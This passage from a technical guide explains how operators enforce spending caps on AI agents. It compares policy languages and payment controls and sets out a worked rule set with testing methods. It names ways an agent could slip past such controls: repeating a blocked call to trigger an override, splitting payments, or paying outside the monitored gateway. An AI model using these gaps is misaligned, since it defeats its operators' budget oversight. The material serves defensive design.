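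A bound announced in advance must also be enforced during the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own system checked its time limit only between attempts. One run with a limit of 120 seconds continued for more than 300, until an unrelated default stopped it. After fixing this, they found that the limits themselves were unrealistic. Of 69 ready-made runs, 65 allowed 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts, although a single attempt by a real agent took a median of 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration program that needed only 0.4 seconds.

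Bhardwaj and colleagues now set aside part of the time limit so an interrupted agent can record what it has done. The reserve comes out of the limit, so the announced maximum for the agent's own work stays the same. A money budget can work the same way. With a cap of $250, the gateway could stop ordinary spending at $240 and keep $10 for model calls that summarize the unfinished work.

### Refuse, reduce or ask

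When a payment would exceed the cap, refusing it is the simplest response and the safest default. The gateway should send the agent the remaining amount and the time when more becomes available, since the agent may otherwise keep trying. An agent that knows the remaining amount may split the payment, but all the parts count toward the cap.

For some calls, a smaller amount is more useful than a refusal. A language model can give a shorter answer, and an agent buying 100 units can buy 60 instead. LeanGuard, a policy tool, can repair an over-budget call this way. For an invoice, a partial payment may be worse than none. Paying $10 of a $90 bill uses up the remaining budget, leaves $80 owed and may lead to a late fee.

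Reducing an amount also changes what the agent asked for. In EnfGuard, an event can't be both suppressible and causable, so the enforcer can't replace an approval for $90 with one for $10. It can instead suppress the approval and cause a separate event, such as offer(i,10), which the gateway passes to the agent. The agent then decides whether the smaller amount is useful and, if so, makes a new request.

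Asking a person is best for payments that are unusual but may be legitimate, if they are large enough to justify a review. The enforcer suppresses the approval and causes a request for review. A decision can take hours, and other payments may go through in the meantime, so the gateway should recompute the total when the answer arrives. The person's consent should cover a stated payee and amount, not whatever the agent requests next.

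The bound by Bhardwaj and colleagues excludes runs that are waiting for a person, because nobody can predict how long the reply will take. An operator can set a deadline instead. If nobody has answered within a day, for example, a proactive enforcer can refuse the payment at the next clock tick, without waiting for another event.

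## Choosing a policy language or payment control

To apply a cap, an operator needs a tool that can express it and check it before a payment goes through. General logics such as MFOTL can do this, as can some policy languages that researchers have designed for agents. Payment products also include limits of their own. An operator can compare these tools by whether they can add up an argument such as the amount over a window of time, keep a separate total for each agent or payee, use a calendar day in a stated time zone, distinguish pending calls from settled ones, and count spending by every agent and session that shares the budget.

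AgentLTL, the language for procedural rules mentioned earlier, is one candidate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents another, in which rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check proofs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which gives agents signed tokens that state what they may do and how much they may spend, but is not a policy language in this sense.

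In the table, "code" means that the language has no construct for the purpose, so someone has to write a function.

| Tool | Sum over a window | Total per group | Calendar day in a stated zone | Pending and settled calls | What the total can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFOTL tools (MonPoly, EnfGuard) | built in | built in | date label or midnight event | separate events in the log | everything in the log |
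| AgentLTL | code; call counts built in, without a window | code | code, if calls include the time | code | one trace |
| LeanGuard | code | code, within built-in scopes | code | built in for calls in progress | everything in the monitor's history |
| Agent-C | code | code | code | code | whatever the code reads |
| Sapien | code | code | code, if calls include the time | completed calls only | one task |
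| Agent Identity Protocol | ceiling only | one ceiling per token | expiry time only | optional record of the final cost | needs a separate running total |
| Stripe card limits | built in | per card | UTC only | both count | payments with the card |

### Call counts in AgentLTL

AgentLTL has a built-in count, CalledN, which compares the number of calls to a tool with a fixed number. `CalledN(pay, 20, ≤)` is true if the agent has made at most 20 payments. The count covers the whole trace, so the limit applies per run, not per hour. CalledN identifies calls only by tool name, so it cannot count payments to each payee separately.

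For anything else, Elkoussy and Perez let users supply their own true-or-false functions, which can read the trace and its statistics. Such a function could add up all payment amounts and compare the sum with $250. AgentLTL can also quantify over values in the trace, so a rule can apply a function to each payee in turn. A limit over a time window is harder to write because the record of a call has no timestamp. The function would have to find the time in the call's arguments or results.

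How AgentLTL responds to a violation matters as much as the rule. Its "block-and-warn" setting blocks the call and warns the agent, but if the agent's next call is identical, AgentLTL treats it as a deliberate override and lets it through. This is reasonable for a rule about the order of steps, but it means an agent could break a spending cap by repeating the call. The "soft-block" setting has no override and ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts, three in the experiments. It gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for three of the seven models, because an agent whose run has ended cannot correct its mistake. For a cap, an operator could use soft-block but allow many more blocked attempts.

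In the experiments without enforcement, the seven models satisfied between 86.4% and 98.3% of the rules on the number of calls, but only 11.1% to 68.6% of those on the overall order of calls. The count rules required an exact number of calls to simple arithmetic tools, or none at all. The results show that models sometimes make the wrong number of calls even when the task specifies it, but the experiments did not test an upper limit on spending. Elkoussy and Perez say that their set of constraints does not cover timing, resource consumption or coordination between agents.

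### Sums as code in LeanGuard

LeanGuard has ONCE and SINCE, both with time windows, and PREVIOUS, which refers to the preceding event. It has no operator for sums or counts, so a predicate has to compute any total. A LeanGuard predicate is an ordinary Lean function that can read the history. For agent A's cap, the function would add the amounts of all payments in the last 1,440 minutes to the new payment's amount and compare the result with 250.

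A rule can restrict the history to events that share a principal (the party responsible for a call), a conversation or a resource. If the rule restricts it by principal, the function would receive only that principal's events. The function would then need to do only the arithmetic, because the language would already have grouped the events.

A sum of this kind counts equal payments separately, because the history is a list and two payments of $90 are two entries. But if the history contains the same payment twice, the function counts it twice unless it also compares payment numbers. The same is true of sums that users write for AgentLTL and Sapien.

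Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's decisions match an independent definition of its logic. The proof holds whatever functions the predicates use, so it does not show that a particular function computes the right total. It would still hold if a function left out the new payment. However, the function is written in Lean, so its author can also prove properties of it, for example that each new payment raises the total by exactly the payment's amount.

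LeanGuard has the best support for unfinished calls among the four agent languages. It records a reservation before the tool runs and later records success, failure or an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and any quota it has used, and does not retry the call automatically. One set of its policies also refuses a new call while an earlier one is unresolved. This prevents two simultaneous payments from both using the last of a budget, but one lost reply could hold up all the agent's work.

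These outcomes describe the tool call, and the payment itself may have a different outcome. A payment tool may report success as soon as the provider accepts a payment, days before it settles. To track the payment after that, the rule needs data from the provider.

LeanGuard can also search for a smaller request that the policy would allow. In an example by Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the agent asks to spend another 70. LeanGuard refuses because the total would be 130. The search then tries up to 32 alternatives in order of preference and returns the first one that satisfies both the policy and a separate condition that it preserves what the user wanted. If the alternatives are 50, 40 and 30, the search rejects 50, which would bring the total to 110, and returns 40 with a proof that the policy allows it. The proof applies only to the state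 in which the search ran, so LeanGuard checks the new request again before executing it.

This example is only an illustration. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals after the agents had finished. It found repairs for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values. In 64 of these, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of a travel certificate. The closest cases to a reduced payment were two requests to add mobile data, and the search repaired neither.

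The rest of the evaluation has little to do with totals. In simulated customer service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with LeanGuard executed none. But the policy omitted the benchmark's limits on the total mobile data a customer can add. Sankar and colleagues noticed this omission when they reviewed runs that a language model had flagged as violations. LeanGuard also stopped 72 calls because the connecting software mishandled the precision of prices, which is another reason to record money in whole cents.

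### Agent-C and Sapien

Agent-C's rules consist of five predicates. Forall and Exists describe single calls, while Before, After and Seq relate one call to another. There are no time bounds, counts or sums over many calls. Constraints can use addition, so a rule can limit the sum of any two payments:

`NOT Seq(pay(amount = a), True, pay(amount = b), a + b > 250)`

If each call is limited to $100, two payments never total more than $200, so this rule would never stop A, whose four payments total $300. Rules that count payments are also limited. `NOT Seq(pay(), True, pay(), True)` forbids a second payment, but a rule that allows two and forbids a third is not possible in general, because each predicate relates at most two calls. No combination of predicates can tell a trace with two identical payments from a trace with three.

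A rule can still get a total through `state()`, which calls a read-only function written by the tool's developers. Kamath and colleagues use such a function to check that a refund goes to the payment method used for the order. If a function returned A's spending for the day, the cap would need only one comparison. However, the window, the time zone and the treatment of refunds would all be set inside the function, so someone reading the rule could not see them.

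Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the state that these functions read. This assumption is unlikely to hold if several agents share a budget. For example, two agents could both read a total of $150 and then each pay another $90.

Agent-C's response to a violation could also cause trouble with a cap. It makes the model generate new calls until one complies or the attempts run out. If A has $10 left and asks to pay $90, the model might next produce a $10 payment that satisfies the rule but that nobody asked for. LeanGuard's search at least requires a condition that defines which changes preserve the user's intent. In tests on simulated shop and airline tasks, Agent-C kept every agent within its rules, but Kamath and colleagues report no results on totals.

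A Sapien policy is a pattern of permitted calls. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` allows the agent to send an email only after reading the inbox. A plus sign separates alternatives and 1 stands for no call, so `(1 + pay) . (1 + pay)` allows at most two payments. When a pattern allows a call to repeat, Sapien can collect the calls, with their arguments and results, in a list. Conditions on later calls are Python functions that can read this list and add up its amounts in one line of code.

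Each policy covers a single task, so the list does too. An agent that spends $100 on each of ten tasks has ten separate totals of $100, and a cap of $250 in each policy would let it spend $2,500 overall. This is a familiar problem with per-session budgets. Sapien also records a call only when it returns, so if the surrounding program checks a second payment before the first has returned, the sum does not include the first.

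Tiffany and colleagues have the language model write each policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. That works for limits that follow from the request, such as paying only the amount on an invoice, but a company's daily cap usually doesn't appear in the request. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that rules requiring a person's confirmation can come after Sapien, and a cap could go in the same place.

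They tested the policies by assuming an attacker fully controls the agent. Depending on the model, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62% to 85% on another, whose attacks used tools that the task itself needed. None of these results is specifically about totals, but one failure is relevant. The language model got a parameter's name wrong, so the policy did not restrict the real parameter. With the same mistake in `amount`, a policy would appear to contain a cap but would not enforce it. An operator should therefore write and test the function for a total once, instead of letting a model rewrite it for each task.

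### Budgets in tokens

A token in Prakash's protocol specifies the agent's permitted actions, a budget ceiling in dollars, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the authority on. An agent can give another agent a narrower version of its token without contacting the original issuer. Verification fails if a token grants wider authority than its parent. Verifying the simplest kind of token takes 0.049 milliseconds, so a service can check tokens on every call.

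None of these fields records how much the agent has already spent. If A presents a token with a ceiling of $250 to three services and pays each of them $90, each service receives a payment below the ceiling, but the total is $270. The agent can add a record of what the work cost to the token once the work is finished, but this record is optional and comes too late to stop a payment.

Passing on authority creates the same problem. If A gives each of three helper agents a $250 token, each token grants no more than A's own, but together they allow $750. *Concordat* avoids this by subtracting each child agent's allowance from its parent's budget. With Prakash's tokens, a service that all the payments pass through would have to keep the running total. The tokens can still give that service the applicable ceiling in a form the agent cannot alter.

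### Card limits and gateways

Card companies offer limits on total spending that require no code from the operator. At Stripe and Lithic, these totals include pending and settled payments. A card limit covers every agent and session that uses the card, including any the operator has forgotten.

In return, the operator has to accept the provider's definitions, such as Stripe's UTC day or Lithic's treatment of refunds. An operator who wants a different rule can only look for another setting or provider.

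Language model gateways, such as Cloudflare's and LiteLLM's, do the same for the cost of model calls. They can cover many agents if all the agents' requests go through the gateway. Their main weakness is that both record a request's cost only after it finishes, so several simultaneous requests can exceed the budget.

Each of these products tracks only the money that passes through it. If A paid V1 by card and V2 by bank transfer, the card company would count $180 and the bank $120. Both could enforce a cap of $250 correctly, and A would still spend $300. The bill for A's model calls would be in a third account. Separate limits can keep the total within $250 only if they add up to at most $250, and then any unused part of one limit can't be spent through another account.

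### A general logic or a fixed menu

A fixed set of limits is enough when it includes the required rule and all payments go through one route. For a single agent that pays only by card, a card limit may be enough. A logic with sums becomes useful when the rule has extra conditions, as in the earlier examples of a cap that excludes payments approved by a manager, a refund that counts only while the original payment is in the window, and a total across all of one owner's agents. Each of these requires only a small change to the basic MFOTL formula.

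Menus are easier to read than formulas, at least at first. Anyone can get the gist of a field labelled "daily limit", but its exact meaning is in the provider's documentation, which can be surprising or even contradictory. A formula contains its window, groups and conditions, but the reader has to know the notation and can easily overlook a missing call number.

Language models can help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a shop's written policy into Agent-C rules. With these rules, a small model complied with the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of the tasks, the same results as with rules written by hand. Agent-C has no sums, so this experiment is weak evidence that a model would write a correct spending cap. Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to draft their policies, then corrected them by hand, producing 583 lines of Lean for 43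 tools.

The tools also differ in what their proofs cover. VeriMon's machine-checked proof covers the calculation of sums, while LeanGuard's covers the logic around a sum but not the sum itself. With a card limit, the operator relies on the provider's documentation and on tests with small payments.

Payments by other routes are the hardest problem for both approaches. An MFOTL monitor can add up card payments, bank transfers and model costs in one total if the operator puts all the records in one log. But an enforcer can block a payment only if it receives the request first. An agent that knows a card number could type it into a web page, and a gateway that checks only for calls to the payment tool would miss the purchase. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every consequential tool call passes through LeanGuard, and Tiffany and colleagues make the same assumption. The card company's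 limit still applies to a card payment that bypasses the gateway.

It therefore makes sense to use both, with a card limit as a backup to the operator's own rule. Stripe's limit should rarely block a payment that the gateway has allowed. Its day follows UTC, which has no clock changes, so payments that stay within a sliding cap of $250 per 24 hours also stay within a $250 daily limit at Stripe, as long as the gateway and Stripe count the same payments at the same times. If the agent bypasses the gateway, it can spend at most $500 with the card in any 24 hours, apart from charges that Stripe cannot block.

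## A complete rule set and how to test it

Whichever tool an operator chooses, the policy usually starts as a few sentences of plain English. Suppose a shop has a support agent, S, that refunds customers and buys replacement parts from suppliers. The support manager writes five rules for it:

1. No single payment may exceed $200.
2. The agent may spend at most $500 a day, Chicago time.
3. No customer may receive more than $300 in refunds within 30 days.
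4. The agent may make at most five attempts an hour.
5. Once the agent has spent $400 in a day, a manager must approve any further payment.

Refunds and purchases both take money out of the shop's account, so "payment" here means either one.

### Settling what the sentences mean

| Rule | What the sentence leaves open | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is exactly $200 allowed? Does the price of a part include tax and shipping? | Yes. The amount is the full charge. |
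| 2 | Do refunds and parts share a total? Which payments count, and on which date? Does a supplier's refund free up money? | They share one total. Pending and settled payments count, on the date of approval. Failed and reversed ones do not. A supplier's refund changes nothing. |
| 3 | Is this a calendar month or a sliding window? Do refunds by other agents count? | A sliding window of 30 times 24 hours. Refunds by all agents count. |
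| 4 | Is this a clock hour or any 60 minutes? Do retries and refused requests count? | Any 60 minutes. Retries count, refused requests do not. |
| 5 | Does the $400 include the payment being requested? Do approved payments count? How much does one approval cover? | It does. They do. One payment, with a stated payee and amount. |

A payment counts toward the cap from the time it is approved, because the cap is meant to limit the agent's decisions. Refused requests don't count, because S could otherwise lock itself out by asking repeatedly.

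The table includes the new payment in S, so rule 5 requires approval for any payment that takes the day's total above $400. The rule's phrase "has spent" seems to refer only to earlier payments, but under that reading an agent that had spent $399 could spend its last $101 without approval.

### The five formulas

Amounts are in whole cents and timestamps in seconds. The gateway writes the current date in Chicago into every entry as day(d). The other events are:

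| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ask(k,i,u,x,v,a) | agent u makes attempt k at payment i, of kind x ("refund" or "part"), to v, for amount a |
| allow(i,u,x,v,a) | the gateway approves the payment |
| refuse(k) | the gateway refuses attempt k |
| void(i) | the provider confirms that payment i has failed or been reversed |
| approved(i,v,a) | a manager approves payment i to v for amount a |

The event void(i) replaces the earlier end(i), which also marked settlement. Under these rules a payment counts the same before and after it settles.

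Rules 2 and 5 both need the day's total, so it gets a name:

`LET today(u,s) = EXISTS d. (day(d) AND (s <- SUM b; u, d ((NOT void(j)) SINCE[0,1500m) (allow(j,u,y,w,b) AND day(d)))))`

The violations are then:

Rule 1: `allow(i,u,x,v,a) AND a > 20000`

Rule 2: `allow(i,u,x,v,a) AND today(u,s) AND s > 50000`

Rule 3: `allow(i,u,"refund",v,a) AND (s <- SUM b; v ((NOT void(j)) SINCE[0,30d) allow(j,w,"refund",v,b))) AND s > 30000`

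Rule 4: `allow(i,u,x,v,a) AND (c <- CNT k; u ONCE[0,60m) (ask(k,j,u,y,w,b) AND NOT refuse(k))) AND c > 5`

Rule 5: `allow(i,u,x,v,a) AND today(u,s) AND s > 40000 AND NOT (ONCE approved(i,v,a))`

In MonPoly, the letters m and d after a number stand for minutes and days. Basin and colleagues built them in because the default unit is one second. The 1,500-minute window and the date label work as they do in the earlier daily cap.

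When S asks to pay, the enforcer adds the proposed approval to the trace and evaluates all five formulas. If any is true, the enforcer suppresses the approval and the gateway writes refuse(k). A retry still merges with the original payment, because the date comes from day(d). If the formula computed the date from ts(t) inside the sum, each match would include the timestamp t, and a retry two minutes later would count as a second payment unless the formula hid t with EXISTS.

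In MonPoly's log format, one approved refund looks like this:

`@1800457920 day (20270120) ask (6,5,S,refund,C1,14000) allow (5,S,refund,C1,14000)`

### Twelve events

The trace below starts with a refund on 5 January 2027 and continues on the morning of 20 January. All times are Chicago time. The totals include the payment S is requesting, even if the gateway then refuses it.

| Row | Time | Event | Day's total | Customer's 30-day total | Attempts in the last hour | Verdict |
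|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 Jan, 10:00 | payment 1: refund C1 $150 | $150 | $150 | 1 | allow |
| 2 | 20 Jan, 09:00 | payment 2: part from P1, $180; no reply | $180 | | 1 | allow |
| 3 | 09:02 | retry of payment 2 | $180 | | 2 | allow |
| 4 | 09:05 | payment 3: part from P1, $210 | $390 | | 3 | refuse (rule 1) |
| 5 | 09:10 | payment 4: refund C1 $160 | $340 | $310 | 3 | refuse (rule 3) |
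| 6 | 09:12 | payment 5: refund C1 $140 | $320 | $290 | 3 | allow |
| 7 | 09:20 | payment 6: refund C2 $100 | $420 | $100 | 4 | refuse (rule 5) |
| 8 | 09:30 | payment 6 again, now approved | $420 | $100 | 4 | allow |
| 9 | 09:35 | payment 7: part from P1, $90, approved | $510 | | 5 | refuse (rule 2) |
| 10 | 09:40 | P1 reverses payment 2, still pending | $240 | | | none needed |
| 11 | 09:45 | payment 7 again | $330 | | 5 | allow |
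| 12 | 09:50 | payment 8: refund C3 $50 | $380 | $50 | 6 | refuse (rule 4) |

Payment 2 stays in the total while its outcome is unknown. In row 9 the manager has approved the purchase, but approval satisfies only rule 5, so the daily cap still blocks it. The supplier's reversal then removes $180 from the total, and the same purchase goes through ten minutes later.

It is best if the support manager fills in the last column before anyone writes a formula. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) recommends this order for formal specifications in general, with some test cases that the rule must accept and others that it must reject. The first kind catches rules that are too strict, and the second catches rules that are too lax.

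### Mistakes that the example misses

Each rule refuses one request in this trace, but that doesn't make the trace a thorough test. To find out which mistakes it can detect, we can put some into the formulas on purpose and see whether any verdict changes. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a similar check on SimpleMultiSig, a wallet program that requires several signatures. The proof tool correctly failed to prove the specification for each of 32 deliberately faulty versions of the program.

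For the support agent, the faults go into the formulas:

| Mistake | First verdict that changes |
|---|---|
| reversed payments stay in the total | row 11: $510, refused |
| each retry has its own payment number | row 6: $500 without approval, refused |
| refused requests count as attempts | row 8: seven attempts, refused |
| rule 2 has `>=` instead of `>` | none |
| dates are in UTC | none |
| rule 3 has a 31-day window | none |

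The last three go unnoticed because no daily total is exactly $500, no payment is close to midnight, and C1's refunds are only 15 days apart.

Mistakes in formal rules are common, at least among learners. Cunha and Macedo used a collection of student attempts to formalize requirements for a course database. For "Only students can be enrolled in courses", students had submitted 161 wrong versions that differed in meaning. The average over 15 such requirements was 137. The most common wrong version of the enrollment rule bars professors from enrolling, and it passed both of the sample tests in the paper.

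For a spending cap, a rule that is too lax is more dangerous than one that is too strict. *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of how novices write software models, found that about 7% of their formulas were too permissive in simpler logics and about 15% in first-order or temporal logic. Experience doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found misconceptions about linear temporal logic in a study of both researchers and learners. Neither study involved sums or payments, but both are good reasons to run a formula on traces instead of relying on a careful reading.

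Cunha and Macedo mainly studied how well the language model GPT-5 writes test cases from plain-English requirements. They conclude that it was already quite effective and that its tests detected many of the students' errors. Their requirements describe fixed structures with no timing, so a model might do worse on rules with time windows and dates.

### Boundary tests

A boundary test places a total or an event at a limit, then just to either side of it. Each rule should run alone in these tests, since another rule might otherwise refuse the payment first. For example, rule 5 would refuse a payment that brought the daily total to $500.01 without approval, even if rule 2 were missing.

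| Rule | Must pass | Must be refused | Mistake exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | payments of $199.99 and $200.00 | $200.01 | `>=` instead of `>` |
| 2, amount | daily totals of $499.99 and $500.00 | $500.01 | the same, or a limit in dollars with a log in cents |
| 2, date | $300 at 23:59:59 and $300 one second later | $300 at 00:00:00 and $300 at 23:59:59 on the same date | wrong time zone |
| 3, amount | customer totals of $299.99 and $300.00 | $300.01 | `>=` instead of `>` |
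| 3, window | two $200 refunds exactly 30 days apart, or one second more | one second less than 30 days apart | wrong bracket or window length |
| 4 | a sixth attempt 3,600 or 3,601 seconds after the first | 3,599 seconds after the first | wrong bracket |
| 5 | totals of $399.99 and $400.00 without approval | $400.01 without approval | new payment left out of the total |

In the example trace, S could test rule 4 by repeating its last request. At 09:59:59 the request would still be the sixth attempt within an hour. At 10:00:00 the attempt from 09:00 would leave the window, and the gateway would allow the refund.

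The date test should also run on the day the clocks go back, when payments at 00:00:00 and 23:59:59 are 89,999 seconds apart, one second inside the 1,500-minute window. A 24-hour window would miss the first payment. None of the five sentences covers a retry across midnight. If S first tries a payment at 23:59 and repeats it at 00:01, the formula counts the payment once on each date. This is the cautious reading, but the manager should know about it.

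Published examples can also fail to test the edge of a window. In their guide to MonPoly, Basin and colleagues print a 30-day rule with the window [0,30), while the formula file for the same rule has [0,30]. Both windows give the same results on their sample log, because Alice's withdrawals are 20 days apart and Charlie's are 40. If Alice made her second $6,000 withdrawal on day 40 instead of day 30, [0,30] would give a total of $12,000 and [0,30) would give $6,000.

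A change of units can also make two equivalent rules differ. In their 2015 paper on aggregations, Basin and colleagues write a 31-day window as [0,31) in MFOTL and as a difference of at most 30 in SQL. These agree if timestamps are whole days. If an engineer switches to seconds and multiplies both numbers by 86,400, the SQL window becomes almost a day shorter than the MFOTL one.

*Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024), a paper on models of real-time systems, describes a general way to find such tests. The method alters a timed property to represent a developer's likely misreading, then searches for a trace that satisfies the original but not the altered version. Some alterations yield no test; for example, if every train in a model leaves a crossing within 122 seconds, every train also leaves within 300, so no trace of that model can distinguish the two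 limits. For rule 3, a trace can reveal a 31-day window only if it contains refunds to one customer at least 30 but less than 31 days apart.

### Transformation tests

A boundary test needs someone to work out the right verdict. A transformation test avoids this by changing a trace in a way that has a known effect, then comparing the results before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu and gives the simple example that changing the sign of a number must not change its square. One such relation can check any number of automatically generated traces.

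| Change to the trace | What must hold | Mistake exposed |
|---|---|---|
| split one payment into two equal ones at the same moment | same daily total and same verdict from the gross cap | equal payments merge |
| rename agents, payees and payments one-to-one | same totals and verdicts | special treatment of a name, or two names read as one |
| move all events by one day | same verdicts from the sliding limits | fixed dates or calendar months in a sliding rule |
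| write an entry twice with the same payment and attempt numbers | same totals and verdicts | duplicates count twice |
| add payments by another agent to a supplier | same totals for S | missing grouping variable |

For the split, suppose two $90 parts replace the $180 part. They come from the same supplier and appear in the same log entry, but have different payment numbers. The total must stay at $180. If it falls to $90, the formula omits the payment number or uses a timestamp or time-point index instead. The two amounts must be equal, because even the faulty formula would count payments of $100 and $80 separately.

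The split test is not valid for rules 1, 4 and 5. Splitting a payment can turn a forbidden $240 payment into two permitted payments of $120 under rule 1, adds an attempt under rule 4, and means each half needs its own approval under rule 5. The test should also run on a finished log with a monitor, because an enforcer that received row 9's $90 as two requests for $45 could allow the first, which brings the total to $465, and refuse only the second, which would bring it to $510.

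Renaming finds more errors if the new names are easy to mishandle. If customers 17 and 18 become 0071 and 71, a program that reads identifiers as numbers will merge them, and the customer totals will change. A separate test gives two customers the same name and checks that no total falls. If C2 were renamed C1 in the example, the refund in row 8 would bring C1's total to $390, and rule 3 would refuse it.

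Moving a trace by one day reveals whether rule 3 wrongly uses a calendar month only if one refund moves into a new month and the other doesn't. Refunds on 15 and 31 January would work, since they move to 16 January and 1 February, but the example trace would have to move by 12 days. A one-day move can't reveal whether rule 4 wrongly uses a clock hour, because every event keeps its time of day. A move of 14 hours and 30 minutes can, because it puts row 8 at midnight. A count per clock hour would then drop from six to three in row 12 and allow the refund. This move should also change rule 2's daily total from $420 to $100, because row 8 now falls on a new date.

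### Adding up the parts

Another relation compares a total with the totals of its parts. Rigger and Su (2020) used it in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* to test database programs. They split a query into three, which return the rows for which a condition is true, false or unknown, and compared the combined results with those of the original query. They found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, 77 of them logic bugs, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that summarizes software research.

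The method also works for aggregations. The paper's slides describe a bug in which a table's largest value differed from the largest value among its parts. An average requires separate sums and counts, because averaging two averages usually gives the wrong result.

For agent S, the day's total must equal the refunds plus the parts. After row 8, refunds are $240 and parts are $180, which add up to $420. On a day without refunds, the test must treat the missing refund total as zero.

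### How far such tests can be trusted

Terragni's group implemented 36 relations for language tasks and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The relations failed in 18% of tests on average, but when the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, about 62% were real errors. A false alarm can occur when a paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence or when two different answers are both acceptable. This is less of a problem for spending rules because their totals are exact and their verdicts are either "allow" or "refuse". If the relation is right for the rule, any failure comes from an error in the formula, the tool or the test itself.

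Transformation tests still miss errors that affect both traces equally. If someone typed $600 instead of $500 as the daily cap, every relation in the table above would still hold. Catching that kind of mistake requires the totals and verdicts the manager worked out by hand.

If a random trace generator chooses every payee from a large set, hardly any customer receives two refunds, so rule 3 rarely has more than one refund to add up. To avoid this problem when comparing monitors, Schneider and colleagues made their generator reuse recent values with a set probability. They then ran 1,000 random formulas for each combination of formula size and number of variables, with four traces per formula. A generator for agent S should likewise repeat customers and amounts, and it should place some payments near midnight.

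An engineer can rewrite the formula into an equivalent one instead of changing the trace. Basin and colleagues found two equivalent formulas about future events for which MonPoly reported the same match one time point apart. For a limit on past totals, replacing ONCE with an equivalent SINCE should not change the verdict or when the monitor reports it.

Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations and running them whenever the model or its instructions change. For a spending rule, a new monitor version or a change in the log format is an equally good reason to rerun them, because either can change a total even if nobody edits the formula.
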